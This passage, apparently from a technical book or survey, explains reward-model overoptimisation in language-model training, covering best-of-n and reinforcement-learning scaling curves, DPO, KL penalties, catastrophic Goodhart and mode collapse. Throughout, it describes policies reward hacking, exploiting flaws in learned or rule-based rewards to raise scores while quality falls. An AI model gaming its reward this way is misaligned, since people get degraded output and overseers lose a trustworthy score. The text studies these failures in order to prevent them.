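Best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which means choosing from about 1,400 responses. It would lose all of its gain at 25 nats, but getting that far would require about 200 billion responses per prompt. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e², or about 55 nats, and no comparable limit keeps it from going further. An ordinary training run can therefore reach the part of the curve where quality collapses, while best-of-n rarely will.

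The example follows the pattern in the experiments. Reinforcement learning needed more divergence both to improve the gold score and to damage it, and its peak was higher. The same KL divergence can therefore correspond to very different amounts of optimisation under the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found that human raters judged summaries from the two methods to be about equally good at the same average reward.

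### How far to trust the curves

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning curve is less satisfactory because its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start of training. The researchers kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well. They never found a good formula for the proxy score.

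The position of the reinforcement learning peak is also very sensitive to β. In the invented example, reducing β from 0.2 to 0.18 would move the peak from 55 nats to 106. A developer who estimated β from the early part of a run could easily stop much too soon or too late.

Larger proxy models had smaller values of β, so true quality began to fall only after more optimization. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, even large proxy models did little better than chance. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, although using four times as many did. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a better score and gained less than the smaller policy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

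One riddle from the experiment shows what the selected answers looked like. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the proxy had only 12 million parameters.

| Number of responses | Subject of the chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
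| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

A sponge is the right answer, yet the pothole got a higher gold score, so the gold model is also an imperfect measure of quality. The curves show the gap between two reward models. The researchers acknowledge that this leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. The table also shows how irregular the results for a single question can be. The smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

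### Preference training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the policy on people's choices without building a reward model first. It uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where β is again the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z$$

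The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so the term with Z cancels. Developers can therefore put the policy's own probabilities into the formula and train it directly to predict which response people chose:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

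Here σ turns a score difference into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. To predict a choice with 73% confidence, the policy has to raise the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by a factor of exp(1/β). That factor is 7.4 with β = 0.5 and about 22,000 with β = 0.1, so a small β lets training move the policy a long way.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on the Reddit summaries. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β, and used GPT-4 to compare each model's summaries with human-written ones. The models' win rate again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weaker penalties (lower β), it often peaked after only a quarter of a pass through the data.

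The reinforcement learning curve of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. The best-of-n form, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve, so the data don't favour one over the other. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Correcting for length changed the curve but didn't remove the decline.

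Rafailov and colleagues argue that this happens even without a separate reward model to exploit because the comparisons determine so little about the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and people have compared only two of them, choosing each one once. If the reference model gives those two equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the policy does too. The policy could give each of them 50%, or give each 1% and leave 98% for the response nobody has judged. In a small simulation, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

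### Accurate judges that make poor rewards

If reward models fail because they are inaccurate, a more accurate one should be safer to optimise. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) tested this on creative writing. The reward models were language models that read two stories and named the better one, either immediately or after writing out some reasoning. The gold judge was a larger model trained on Reddit votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs.

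The judges that reasoned before answering matched the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. But when the researchers used the judges to train policies, which wrote new stories throughout training, the judges that answered immediately produced the better peak result in seven of eight matched settings.

One policy trained with a reasoning judge reached a gold Elo rating of 803, then fell to 501 by the end of the run. Another policy, trained with the same kind of judge before the judge had learned from any gold labels, ended at 542. On the usual Elo scale from chess, a 302-point gap means the first policy at its best would beat its final version in about 85% of comparisons.

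The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. The ranking also depends on the gold judge, and a smaller follow-up with another judge was inconclusive. Even so, the result is a reason not to choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed test. Rafailov and colleagues had similarly found that, among models of the same size, how well a policy predicted people's choices had little relation to how well it wrote.

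### How far to optimise

Aouad and colleagues asked in September 2026 how much divergence a given number of comparisons can justify. Besides the ceiling on the gain in quality described earlier, they proved that, with well-chosen comparisons and a suitable proxy, a policy can reach that ceiling to within a constant factor. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the best achievable gain therefore grows roughly as

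$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The practical advice is to set K close to log(pM), where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons and p is 1%. Then pM is 1,000 and K should be about 6.9 nats. For best-of-n, that means choosing from about 2,700 responses. A smaller K would miss some of the possible improvement.

Extra data justifies little extra optimisation. Doubling the number of comparisons, M, adds only 0.69 nats to the recommended budget. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the square root of log M by 41%.

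To test the formula, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses each, and recorded the peak gold score each proxy reached. With the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. The results were similar when they reweighted the responses to imitate the best policy under a KL penalty. The pattern also held with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones.

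These results are good evidence that the benefit of extra comparisons grows very slowly, but weaker evidence for the square root in √log M. A curve based on plain log M explained 99.0% of the variation in the same test, and fit slightly better than √log M when the smallest proxy had noisy labels. The test covers only the part of the formula that depends on data, and the researchers haven't yet tested it with human preferences or by training a policy.

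A developer should therefore be cautious about applying the 6.9-nat figure to reinforcement learning, which uses much more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. The value of p is also hard to know in practice. Once K passes log(pM), the ceiling merely flattens, whereas the gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments fell. The formula gives a rough idea of when further optimisation stops helping, but only a separate measure of true quality can show that a particular policy has started to get worse.

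### A letter count compared with a learned reward

A weaker KL penalty shifts probability towards whatever scores highest, whether the reward is learned or a letter count. The model can end up repeating a few stock phrases in every answer, as in the 2020 summaries.

But a learned reward usually gives incoherent text a lower score. Stiennon and colleagues took the first three sentences of a post and shuffled them. Their larger reward model scored the original order higher 75.5% of the time, whereas the order had little effect on ROUGE and would have none on a letter counter. This sensitivity to order is probably one reason why optimizing for the reward models could improve summaries for longer than optimizing for ROUGE could.

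But the protection is uneven. In a test comparing a post's title with the same title written twice, the larger model scored the single title higher only 58.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the smaller model. Repetition is one of the most common ways for text to collapse, yet the larger model barely penalised it in this test. The model was trained on people's judgements of ordinary summaries, and they would rarely have had to reject one that said everything twice.

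A learned reward can also fail while the text stays fluent. The answers about tornadoes and potholes are grammatical, so a grammar or perplexity check would probably miss the problem. By contrast, an uncapped letter bonus eventually favours text that anyone can recognise as nonsense.

More data can make a reward model a better proxy, but it can't make a letter counter measure the quality of prose. A letter counter's errors are easy to predict, though. The developer knows before training that "eeee…" will get the highest score, and can cap the count at 25. With a reward model, nobody knows in advance which strange text will score highest, or at what score quality will start to fall.

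## The KL penalty: how it works, what it protects and where it fails

A developer often can't predict which strange text will earn a high reward, but can penalise all unusual text. The KL penalty does this by subtracting points from the reward as the policy moves away from the reference model. The developer doesn't need to list possible failures, and the penalty works whether the reward comes from a letter counter or a reward model.

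### Computing the penalty token by token

A model can write too many possible responses to compute the KL divergence exactly, so training estimates it from the responses the policy has just written. Lambert's code runs each response through the frozen reference model and, for each token, subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the policy's. The estimate is the sum of these differences.

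Suppose the text so far is "The weather today is" and the policy continues with "cold and wet".

| Token | Probability under the reference model | Probability under the policy | Difference in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| and | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| wet | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The policy is now six times as likely to write this response, so the total is ln 6, or 1.79 nats. With β = 0.1, training subtracts 0.18 from the reward. The word "and" adds nothing to the total, since both models give it the same probability.

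If training has made a response less probable, the total is negative, and subtracting it slightly raises the reward. Averaged over everything the policy writes, the total equals the KL divergence, which is never negative. An estimate from one response can be far off, so programs average over many. Some add the penalty directly to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

### From melodies to language models

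The penalty came to text generation from music. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, started with a network that had learned to predict the next note of a melody. Its tunes wandered and often repeated the same note. The researchers wanted to reward it for obeying rules of music theory, but they didn't trust hand-made rules to capture what makes a melody good. They therefore kept a frozen copy of the network and trained a second one to maximise

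$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[r]/c - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

Here q is the network being trained, p is the frozen copy and c sets how much the rules count. Multiplying by c gives the modern form, with c in place of β. The idea comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent is penalised for departing from a default behaviour.

A simpler version only added the frozen copy's log-probability to the reward. The best policy for that objective always picks the best note. Also subtracting the new network's log-probability turns the term into a KL divergence, which discourages the network from always making the same choice. Listeners rated the resulting melodies as more pleasing than the original network's. The same method also raised the share of valid molecules produced by a network that wrote chemical formulas.

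Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, then worked on chatbots that learned from a fixed set of recorded conversations. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, followed both papers when they trained GPT-2 to write happier or more descriptive continuations of stories, and to summarise articles. Their modified reward is the one in common use:

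$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The researchers used the penalty for three purposes. It keeps some randomness in the policy and keeps its output close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. In the story tasks, it was also part of the goal, because people judged only the style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. A model trained on a sentiment score without the penalty continued a romantic passage with "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

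### Setting and adapting β

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence, G, and let a controller adjust β after each update. With D for the current divergence, the controller works out an error e and then a new β:

$$e = \frac{D - G}{G}, \qquad \beta_{\text{new}} = \beta_{\text{old}} \times (1 + 0.1\,e)$$

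The controller never lets e go below −0.2 or above 0.2.

If the target is 10 nats and the policy has reached 11, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 15 nats the error would be 0.5, but the controller caps it at 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At that rate, β doubles in about 35 updates.

The KL targets were 10 nats for happy continuations and 6 for descriptive ones. Each continuation had 24 tokens, so 10 nats is about 0.4 per token, and a typical token became about one and a half times as probable as before. For summaries, the researchers fixed β at 0.1 or 0.03. Lambert reports that developers later returned to a small fixed β, when they use the penalty at all.

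### The bug that flipped two signs

In one of these runs, the reward had the wrong sign because Ziegler and colleagues had introduced a bug while rewriting the code, so the model trained towards negative sentiment. The labelling instructions told people to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when the run had finished.

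The text was fluent, although a flipped reward would usually produce gibberish. The paper attributes this to the same bug also flipping the sign of the KL penalty. A penalty with the wrong sign would by itself reward the model for abandoning ordinary language, but the explanation makes sense if "the reward" means the combined quantity R = r − βk, where k is the log-ratio in the penalty. Flipping the sign of R gives −r + βk, which rewards the model for both bad ratings and strange text. Flipping the penalty's sign again gives −r − βk, which rewards the worst ratings while still penalizing the model for leaving ordinary English. The paper doesn't describe the code, but this reading fits its account of a model that still trained towards natural language.

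Fluency and desired content are mixed together in ordinary runs, but the accident separated them. The KL penalty kept the sentences fluent but had no effect on whether the content was what anyone wanted.

### The argument for charging by distance

The rationale for the KL penalty is that the reference model writes well, and training can damage the writing only by moving the policy far from that model. Penalizing distance should therefore prevent the damage while still allowing small, useful changes.

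The reference model generally writes fluently, but what it writes can be inaccurate. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 of the original GPT-2's summaries of Reddit posts and found that only 6 made no unsupported statements. After training, 26 out of 30 met that standard, mainly because the model had learned to copy whole sentences. A strong enough KL penalty would have preserved the original model's errors along with its grammar. It would also preserve verbal habits, so if the reference model already mentioned goblins too often, the penalty would help preserve that habit.

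### How much can change within a few nats?

A small KL divergence from the reference model guarantees similar quality only when the divergence is very small. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, a policy's average on any bounded score can differ from the reference model's by at most √(D/2) of the score's range, where D is the KL divergence in nats. If a judge rates quality from 0 to 10, a policy at 0.02 nats can lose at most 1 point on average. At 2 nats the limit is 10 points, which is the whole scale, so the inequality no longer guarantees anything about quality.

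Ordinary training uses more than that. With a KL divergence of 10 nats, a policy could always give a response that the reference model writes once in 22,000 tries. Such a response might be excellent or useless. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* notes that a small, well-aimed change can alter a policy's behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence, and that other changes increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or true quality.

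The measure is even less reliable for longer texts. Once a model has started repeating itself or gone silent, continuing to do so adds little to the penalty, as in the earlier examples, but many small, harmless changes of wording can add up to a large penalty. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, the share of news summaries that opened with the article's first three words rose from 10.4% to 77.6%, despite a KL penalty with β = 0.1.

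In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model and a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries without a KL penalty. Both ended at almost the same KL divergence from their starting points, but the smaller model still wrote good summaries while the larger one had collapsed. A developer could not have identified the collapsed model from the divergences alone.

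### Catastrophic Goodhart

A small divergence can even allow an unlimited proxy reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved this for heavy-tailed rewards, where very high scores become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. In symbols, with s for a score,

$$\lim_{s \to \infty} e^{ts}\, P(r > s) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

If the reference model's rewards have this property, then for any target M and any positive limit ε, however small, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL divergence below ε.

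The proof constructs such a policy. It takes all the responses that score above some threshold s and raises their combined probability to c/s, for a constant c. They then add roughly c points to the average. The cost is about

$$\frac{c}{s}\,\log\frac{1}{P(r > s)}$$

which shrinks to zero as s grows if the tail is heavy. The table works this out for c = 10. In one case the original chance of a score above s is 1/s³, which is a heavy tail. In the other it is e⁻ˢ, which is not.

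| Threshold s | New probability of exceeding it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

Every entry adds about 10 points to the average reward. With the exponential tail, the KL divergence stays near 10 nats. With the heavy tail, a developer would judge from the divergence that the policy is almost identical to the reference model. In a sense it is, because at least 99% of its responses are ordinary. So if the high scores are errors, true quality doesn't change, however high the average reward rises. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

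The formula for the best policy also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed. Its normalising constant Z, the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, is then infinite at every β. No best policy exists, because there is a series of policies with ever higher rewards.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that in an ordinary run with a fixed β, the reward and the divergence would more likely grow together. They are more worried about runs that hold the divergence near a target, as Ziegler's controller did. Once the divergence reaches the target, a policy can still raise its reward without diverging further by making its rare hacks more extreme.

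### Does a letter bonus meet the condition?

If responses are limited to 100 letters, a reward of one point per e can't exceed 100 points, so it can't have a heavy tail. If the average KL divergence from the reference model is at most 0.02 nats, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average reward to 10 points.

Without a length limit, how quickly high counts of the letter e become rare depends on how often the reference model writes very long texts. If the model has the same small chance of stopping after every token, the chance of reaching a given length falls exponentially as that length grows, and the chance of reaching a given number of e's falls exponentially too. A model that got stuck in loops and hardly ever stopped might produce a heavier tail. In practice, every program sets a maximum length.

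The letter bonus therefore fails for a more ordinary reason, which is that the developer has set β too low. In the three-response example, "eeee…" becomes the dominant response when β drops below 0.42. The policy is then 200 nats from the reference model, so the divergence is easy to see.

Reward models have no obvious maximum score, so Kwa and colleagues tested two of them on 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model. Most of the scores looked close to a bell curve, which has a light tail, though one of the tests on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that one reward model would overrate. The best scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. Using it in 1% of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02. The search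 covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out exploits that require less divergence.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then true quality grows without limit as β approaches zero. But over-optimisation still happens in practice with reward models that appear light-tailed. They suggest this is because the errors aren't independent of quality. In their example, a reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly but makes large errors on middling ones. Selecting for extremely high scores then picks mostly overrated middling responses, and average quality returns to where it started.

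### χ² and Rényi penalties

The KL divergence is vulnerable to heavy tails because it takes the logarithm of how much more probable a response has become. Making a response a billion times more probable counts only about 21 nats, and the average then multiplies that number by the response's new, still small, probability. The χ² divergence averages the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] - 1$$

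In the heavy-tailed case in the table, raising the threshold from 1,000 to a million lowers the KL divergence but increases the χ² divergence a thousandfold, from about 100,000 to about 100 million.

The Rényi divergences form a family with a parameter α, which connects the two:

$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right]$$

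As α approaches 1, this divergence becomes the KL divergence, and at α = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²). Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, proved that for any α above 1, a fixed budget for this divergence limits how far the average reward can rise. The proof covers rewards whose tails fall at least as fast as exp(−s^θ), up to a scale factor, for some θ above zero. That includes many heavy tails, but not the 1/s³ tail in the table. Rewards with that tail have finite variance, so a standard inequality limits the gain for a fixed χ² budget.

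The best policy also changes. A KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by an exponential of its reward r. With α = 2, the multiplier is instead proportional to r − t for some threshold t, and responses that score below t get zero probability. Because this multiplier grows linearly, a very high score has much less influence than under a KL penalty.

The drawback is that a penalty that is severe on rare text also suppresses good text that is rare. In the three-response letter example, a χ² penalty would keep the policy away from "eeee…" at any β a developer might reasonably try. But the e-rich prose that the developer wanted has a log-probability of −20, and it would become the usual response only if β fell below about 0.00000003.

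Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi penalties on rewards with artificially added heavy tails and on reward models attacked with unusual token sequences. In both cases, higher values of α kept the proxy in better agreement with a gold reward than KL did. They acknowledge that open reward models often look light-tailed, so the experiments are better evidence that Rényi penalties can work than that they are often needed.

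### Does the charge improve true quality?

Even if policies often get worse as they move away from the starting model, a KL penalty helps only if it produces a better policy than training without it would. Gao and colleagues tested this by comparing gold scores from reinforcement learning runs with penalties of different strengths. The gold score depended only on the KL divergence from the starting model, so a penalised policy was no better than an unpenalised one at the same distance. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the run early would have done.

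The penalised policies did have higher proxy scores at each distance. That makes sense, because training with the penalty favours policies that gain the most proxy reward per nat, regardless of their true quality. The researchers warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to their training settings, and they tried the penalties with only one size of policy and reward model.

The KL penalty can be useful even if it works like early stopping. Çağatan and Akgün compared it with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for varied choices without using a reference model. They measured how often GPT-4o mini chose a model's summaries over human-written ones. The 1-billion-parameter model won 30–35% of comparisons before reinforcement learning and about 50–55% after a well-behaved run with a KL penalty. When an entropy bonus replaced the penalty at the same learning rate, the model over-optimised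 at every bonus strength. At a learning rate ten times lower, it won about 50% with or without the bonus.

For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, no run with the entropy bonus beat the starting model, even at a twentieth of the learning rate that had worked with the KL penalty. Entropy rose in the runs that over-optimised, so variety alone is a poor safeguard, since gibberish can be extremely varied. But all the runs had the same number of steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether stopping them sooner would have worked as well as the penalty.

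The penalty was also sensitive to β. A small change could turn a good run into an over-optimised one, and a value that worked for one model didn't work for the other, even on the same data.

### The β sweep on writing rules

When the reward checks writing rules, a KL penalty strong enough to protect coherence can also prevent almost all of the improvement in following those rules. Yoon and colleagues trained the small Qwen model, with thinking turned off, at seven values of β from 0 to 0.05. The table shows the two ends of the useful range, along with a run that used a different reward.

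| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.22 | 3.98 |
| Rule reward, β = 0.001 | 41.44 | 2.16 |
| Rule reward, β = 0.05 | 23.00 | 3.98 |
| Rule reward with a likelihood bonus, β = 0.001 | 28.78 | 4.01 |

The strongest penalty restored quality completely, but it kept only 0.78 of the 19.22 points that training had added to constraint satisfaction. The run with the likelihood bonus did better on both measures. The bonus also preserved most of the quality with β at zero, when there was no KL penalty.

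The result is worse than the formula for the best policy would suggest. Suppose the reference model follows a rule once in a thousand tries. Following it every time requires a divergence of at least 6.9 nats, which subtracts at least 0.35 points at β = 0.05, but it adds almost a full point of reward, so the best policy would follow the rule. One possible explanation is that training stopped well short of the best policy. Ziegler and colleagues measured such a gap in their sentiment task: after two million samples, their policy got clearly less reward than the optimum at the same divergence. Another is that the model may have learned its training rules without learning to follow the unfamiliar ones in IFBench.

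A weakness in the KL penalty itself may also contribute. It penalizes a new punctuation mark that a rule requires in the same way as a missing explanation. A β high enough to stop the model from leaving out explanations therefore also discourages the punctuation.

### Loss of variety

Reinforcement learning can make a model's answers less varied while each stays coherent, as with the stories that all ended at a wedding. Researchers disagree about whether a KL penalty prevents this. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that it does, because the best policy under a KL penalty gives a non-zero probability to every response the reference model could write.

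GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (ICLR 2026). They show that under common settings, the objective itself specifies a distribution concentrated on a single high-reward region, so perfect training would produce mode collapse. This happens whichever direction of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model the penalty uses.

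One such setting is a low β. Suppose two good answers are equally likely under the reference model and score 1.00 and 0.95. With β = 0.01, the best policy makes the first answer e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the second, giving it 99.3% of their combined probability. Another such setting is equal rewards, where the best policy keeps the reference model's proportions, as with the capped letter count. A correct answer that was 99 times rarer than another stays 99 times rarer.

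The two papers agree on the mathematics. A non-zero probability can still be negligible. In the letter example at β = 0.4, ordinary prose keeps a probability of about two in a billion, which is a collapse for anyone reading the output.

GX-Chen and colleagues rescale the rewards so that the best policy gives substantial probability to all the high-reward regions. With β = 0.1, for example, an answer that is 99 times rarer than another needs an extra reward of 0.1 × ln 99, or about 0.46, to become equally common. They report that rescaling makes the output of language models and chemical-design models more varied while keeping its quality high.

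*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which a KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the probability that the policy currently gives that outcome, so that rare successes count for more. The penalty then no longer has to prevent collapse, and its coefficient β only sets how close the policy stays to the reference model. This method does not correct a bad reward. If gibberish earned full marks, the method would treat it like any other high-scoring response.

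### Why reasoning models dropped the penalty

Many developers now train reasoning models without a KL penalty. Lambert says they often removed it to help the models learn more. Learning to solve hard problems can require long chains of reasoning that the original model would rarely write, and the penalty lowers the reward for every unusual step. Lambert also argues that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models.

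That is plausible when the program checks the final answer to a mathematics problem, since there are few ways to be right without solving it. It is much less convincing for writing rules. A program can check these too, but they cover less of a response's value, and Yoon and colleagues saw a verifiable reward turn an explanation into one word.

Training can go smoothly without a KL penalty (β = 0). Lambert shows a run on the open model OLMo 2 in which the reward climbed over about a million samples while the KL divergence rose at first and then fluctuated. Shenfeld and colleagues demonstrated that on-policy training tends to find solutions close to the starting model, which probably helps.

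In the same lecture, Lambert lists recent models that act as agents, using tools over many steps. He says that the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and that the recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. Lambert's group tested a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. It made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero in the final recipe.

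### Limiting each step instead

These recipes still restrict the policy, but they compare it with the version that wrote the current batch of responses instead of with the original model. The policy can differ from that version because a long task may begin under one version and finish under another, and because the software that generates text and the software that trains on it calculate slightly different probabilities. In TMax, training was stable on tasks with fewer than five turns and less stable on those with more than ten.

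PPO, an older method, limits the update when the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one moves too far from 1. This ratio can be misleading for rare tokens. Raising a token's probability from 0.000001 to 0.0001 gives a ratio of 100 but hardly changes the text, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 gives a ratio of only 1.8 and changes the text a great deal. DPPO, a newer method, estimates the difference between the old and new distributions more directly and leaves out tokens where it is too large. GLM-5 and Kimi use related filters.

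Limits on the size of each update keep training stable, but they don't keep the policy close to ordinary language. If each of a hundred updates raises the odds of a word by 5%, every step is small, but the odds end up 131 times higher. DeepSeek's practice of replacing the reference model every 400 steps has the same weakness. However, Gao and colleagues noticed that PPO's limit on each step also slowed the policy's drift from its starting point, and that this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty. They didn't know why.

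Current practice therefore varies with the reward. Many recipes for reasoning and agents have no KL penalty. Others keep a small one with a fixed coefficient, such as 0.05 in open-instruct, the Allen Institute's training code, or 0.001, Yoon and colleagues' standard setting.

### Charging only for some tokens or responses

A developer can keep the KL penalty but weaken it where departing from the original model is likely to help. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) trained a small GPT-2 model to add numbers step by step. It had learned on numbers of up to seven digits and then had to add eight-digit numbers. Most of its mistakes came from a few tokens where it treated a long number as if it were shorter. The original model was unusually uncertain at those tokens, and an error there nearly always made the answer wrong.

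They multiplied the penalty at each token by a measure of the original model's confidence, raised to a power k:

$$\left(\frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max}}\right)^{k}$$

H is the entropy of the original model's next-token distribution. It is zero when the model is certain of the next token and reaches its maximum, H_max, when every token is equally likely. If there are ten possible tokens and the model gives two of them a probability of one half each, 1 − H/H_max is about 0.70. Raising this to the power k = 10 shrinks the penalty to about 3% of its usual size, while the penalty stays at full size where the model was certain.

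The model learned the longer sums much better with the weighted penalty. With the ordinary penalty, its probabilities at the critical tokens kept slipping back towards their original values. The weighted penalty can't help where the original model is confidently wrong, and the researchers tested it only on addition. In prose, it might protect grammar and leave more freedom in the choice of the next idea, because a model is usually more confident about grammar. But where a model is uncertain, it may have many bad options as well as good ones.

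*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies training without an answer key. Such training rewards answers that match the majority of the model's own attempts, so a model can score well by giving the same answer to every question. The paper applies the reward's updates and the KL penalty only to the reasoning tokens, not to the final answer. The model therefore can't learn a fixed answer directly. It would have to corrupt the reasoning that leads to the answer, and the paper proves that the KL penalty for doing so grows at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning.

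The proof assumes that corrupted reasoning differs from the reference model's predictions at a fixed share of tokens. If a tenth of the tokens in a 1,000-token solution differ and each adds 0.5 nats to the KL divergence, the total is 50 nats. Repetitive text may not meet that assumption, since a reference model assigns a high probability to a phrase that has already been repeated a few times.

Another option is to apply the penalty only to selected whole responses. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out that a penalty is necessary only where the proxy is wrong, and that elsewhere it slows learning for no benefit. They trained image generators on proxies such as whether a program could read the requested words in the picture. For each image, they compared its rank on the proxy with its average rank on two other reward models. An image that beat 95% of its batch on legible text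 but only 20% and 30% on the other two, an average of 25%, would have a gap of 70 percentage points. They applied the KL penalty only to the images with the largest gaps, about 10% of each batch, and from time to time replaced the reference model with a recent version of the policy.

They report that this prevented reward hacking without slowing training. A similar test for text might apply the penalty only to responses, such as one-word explanations, that pass a rule checker but get low scores from a reward model. The method depends on the other reward models giving low scores to faults that the proxy misses. If they all give high scores to the same fault, such as excessive length, responses with that fault would escape the penalty.

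## Other ways to keep general quality

The KL penalty discourages unusual text even when a rule requires it. A developer who wants both compliance and good answers can add a separate signal about quality to training by changing the reward, adding examples, or choosing when to stop.

### Adding a quality score

Pyatkin and colleagues tried the most direct repair after their model filled its flower-shop answer with keywords. They ran each response through a reward model learned from preferences and combined its score, S, with the reward for following the rules, V:

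$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Seven is roughly the reward model's average score. If a prompt has one rule worth one point, a response that follows the rule earns 2 points if it is above average and 0.5 if it is weaker. A response that breaks the rule earns nothing, however good it is.

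| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rule reward | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Rule reward with quality score | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

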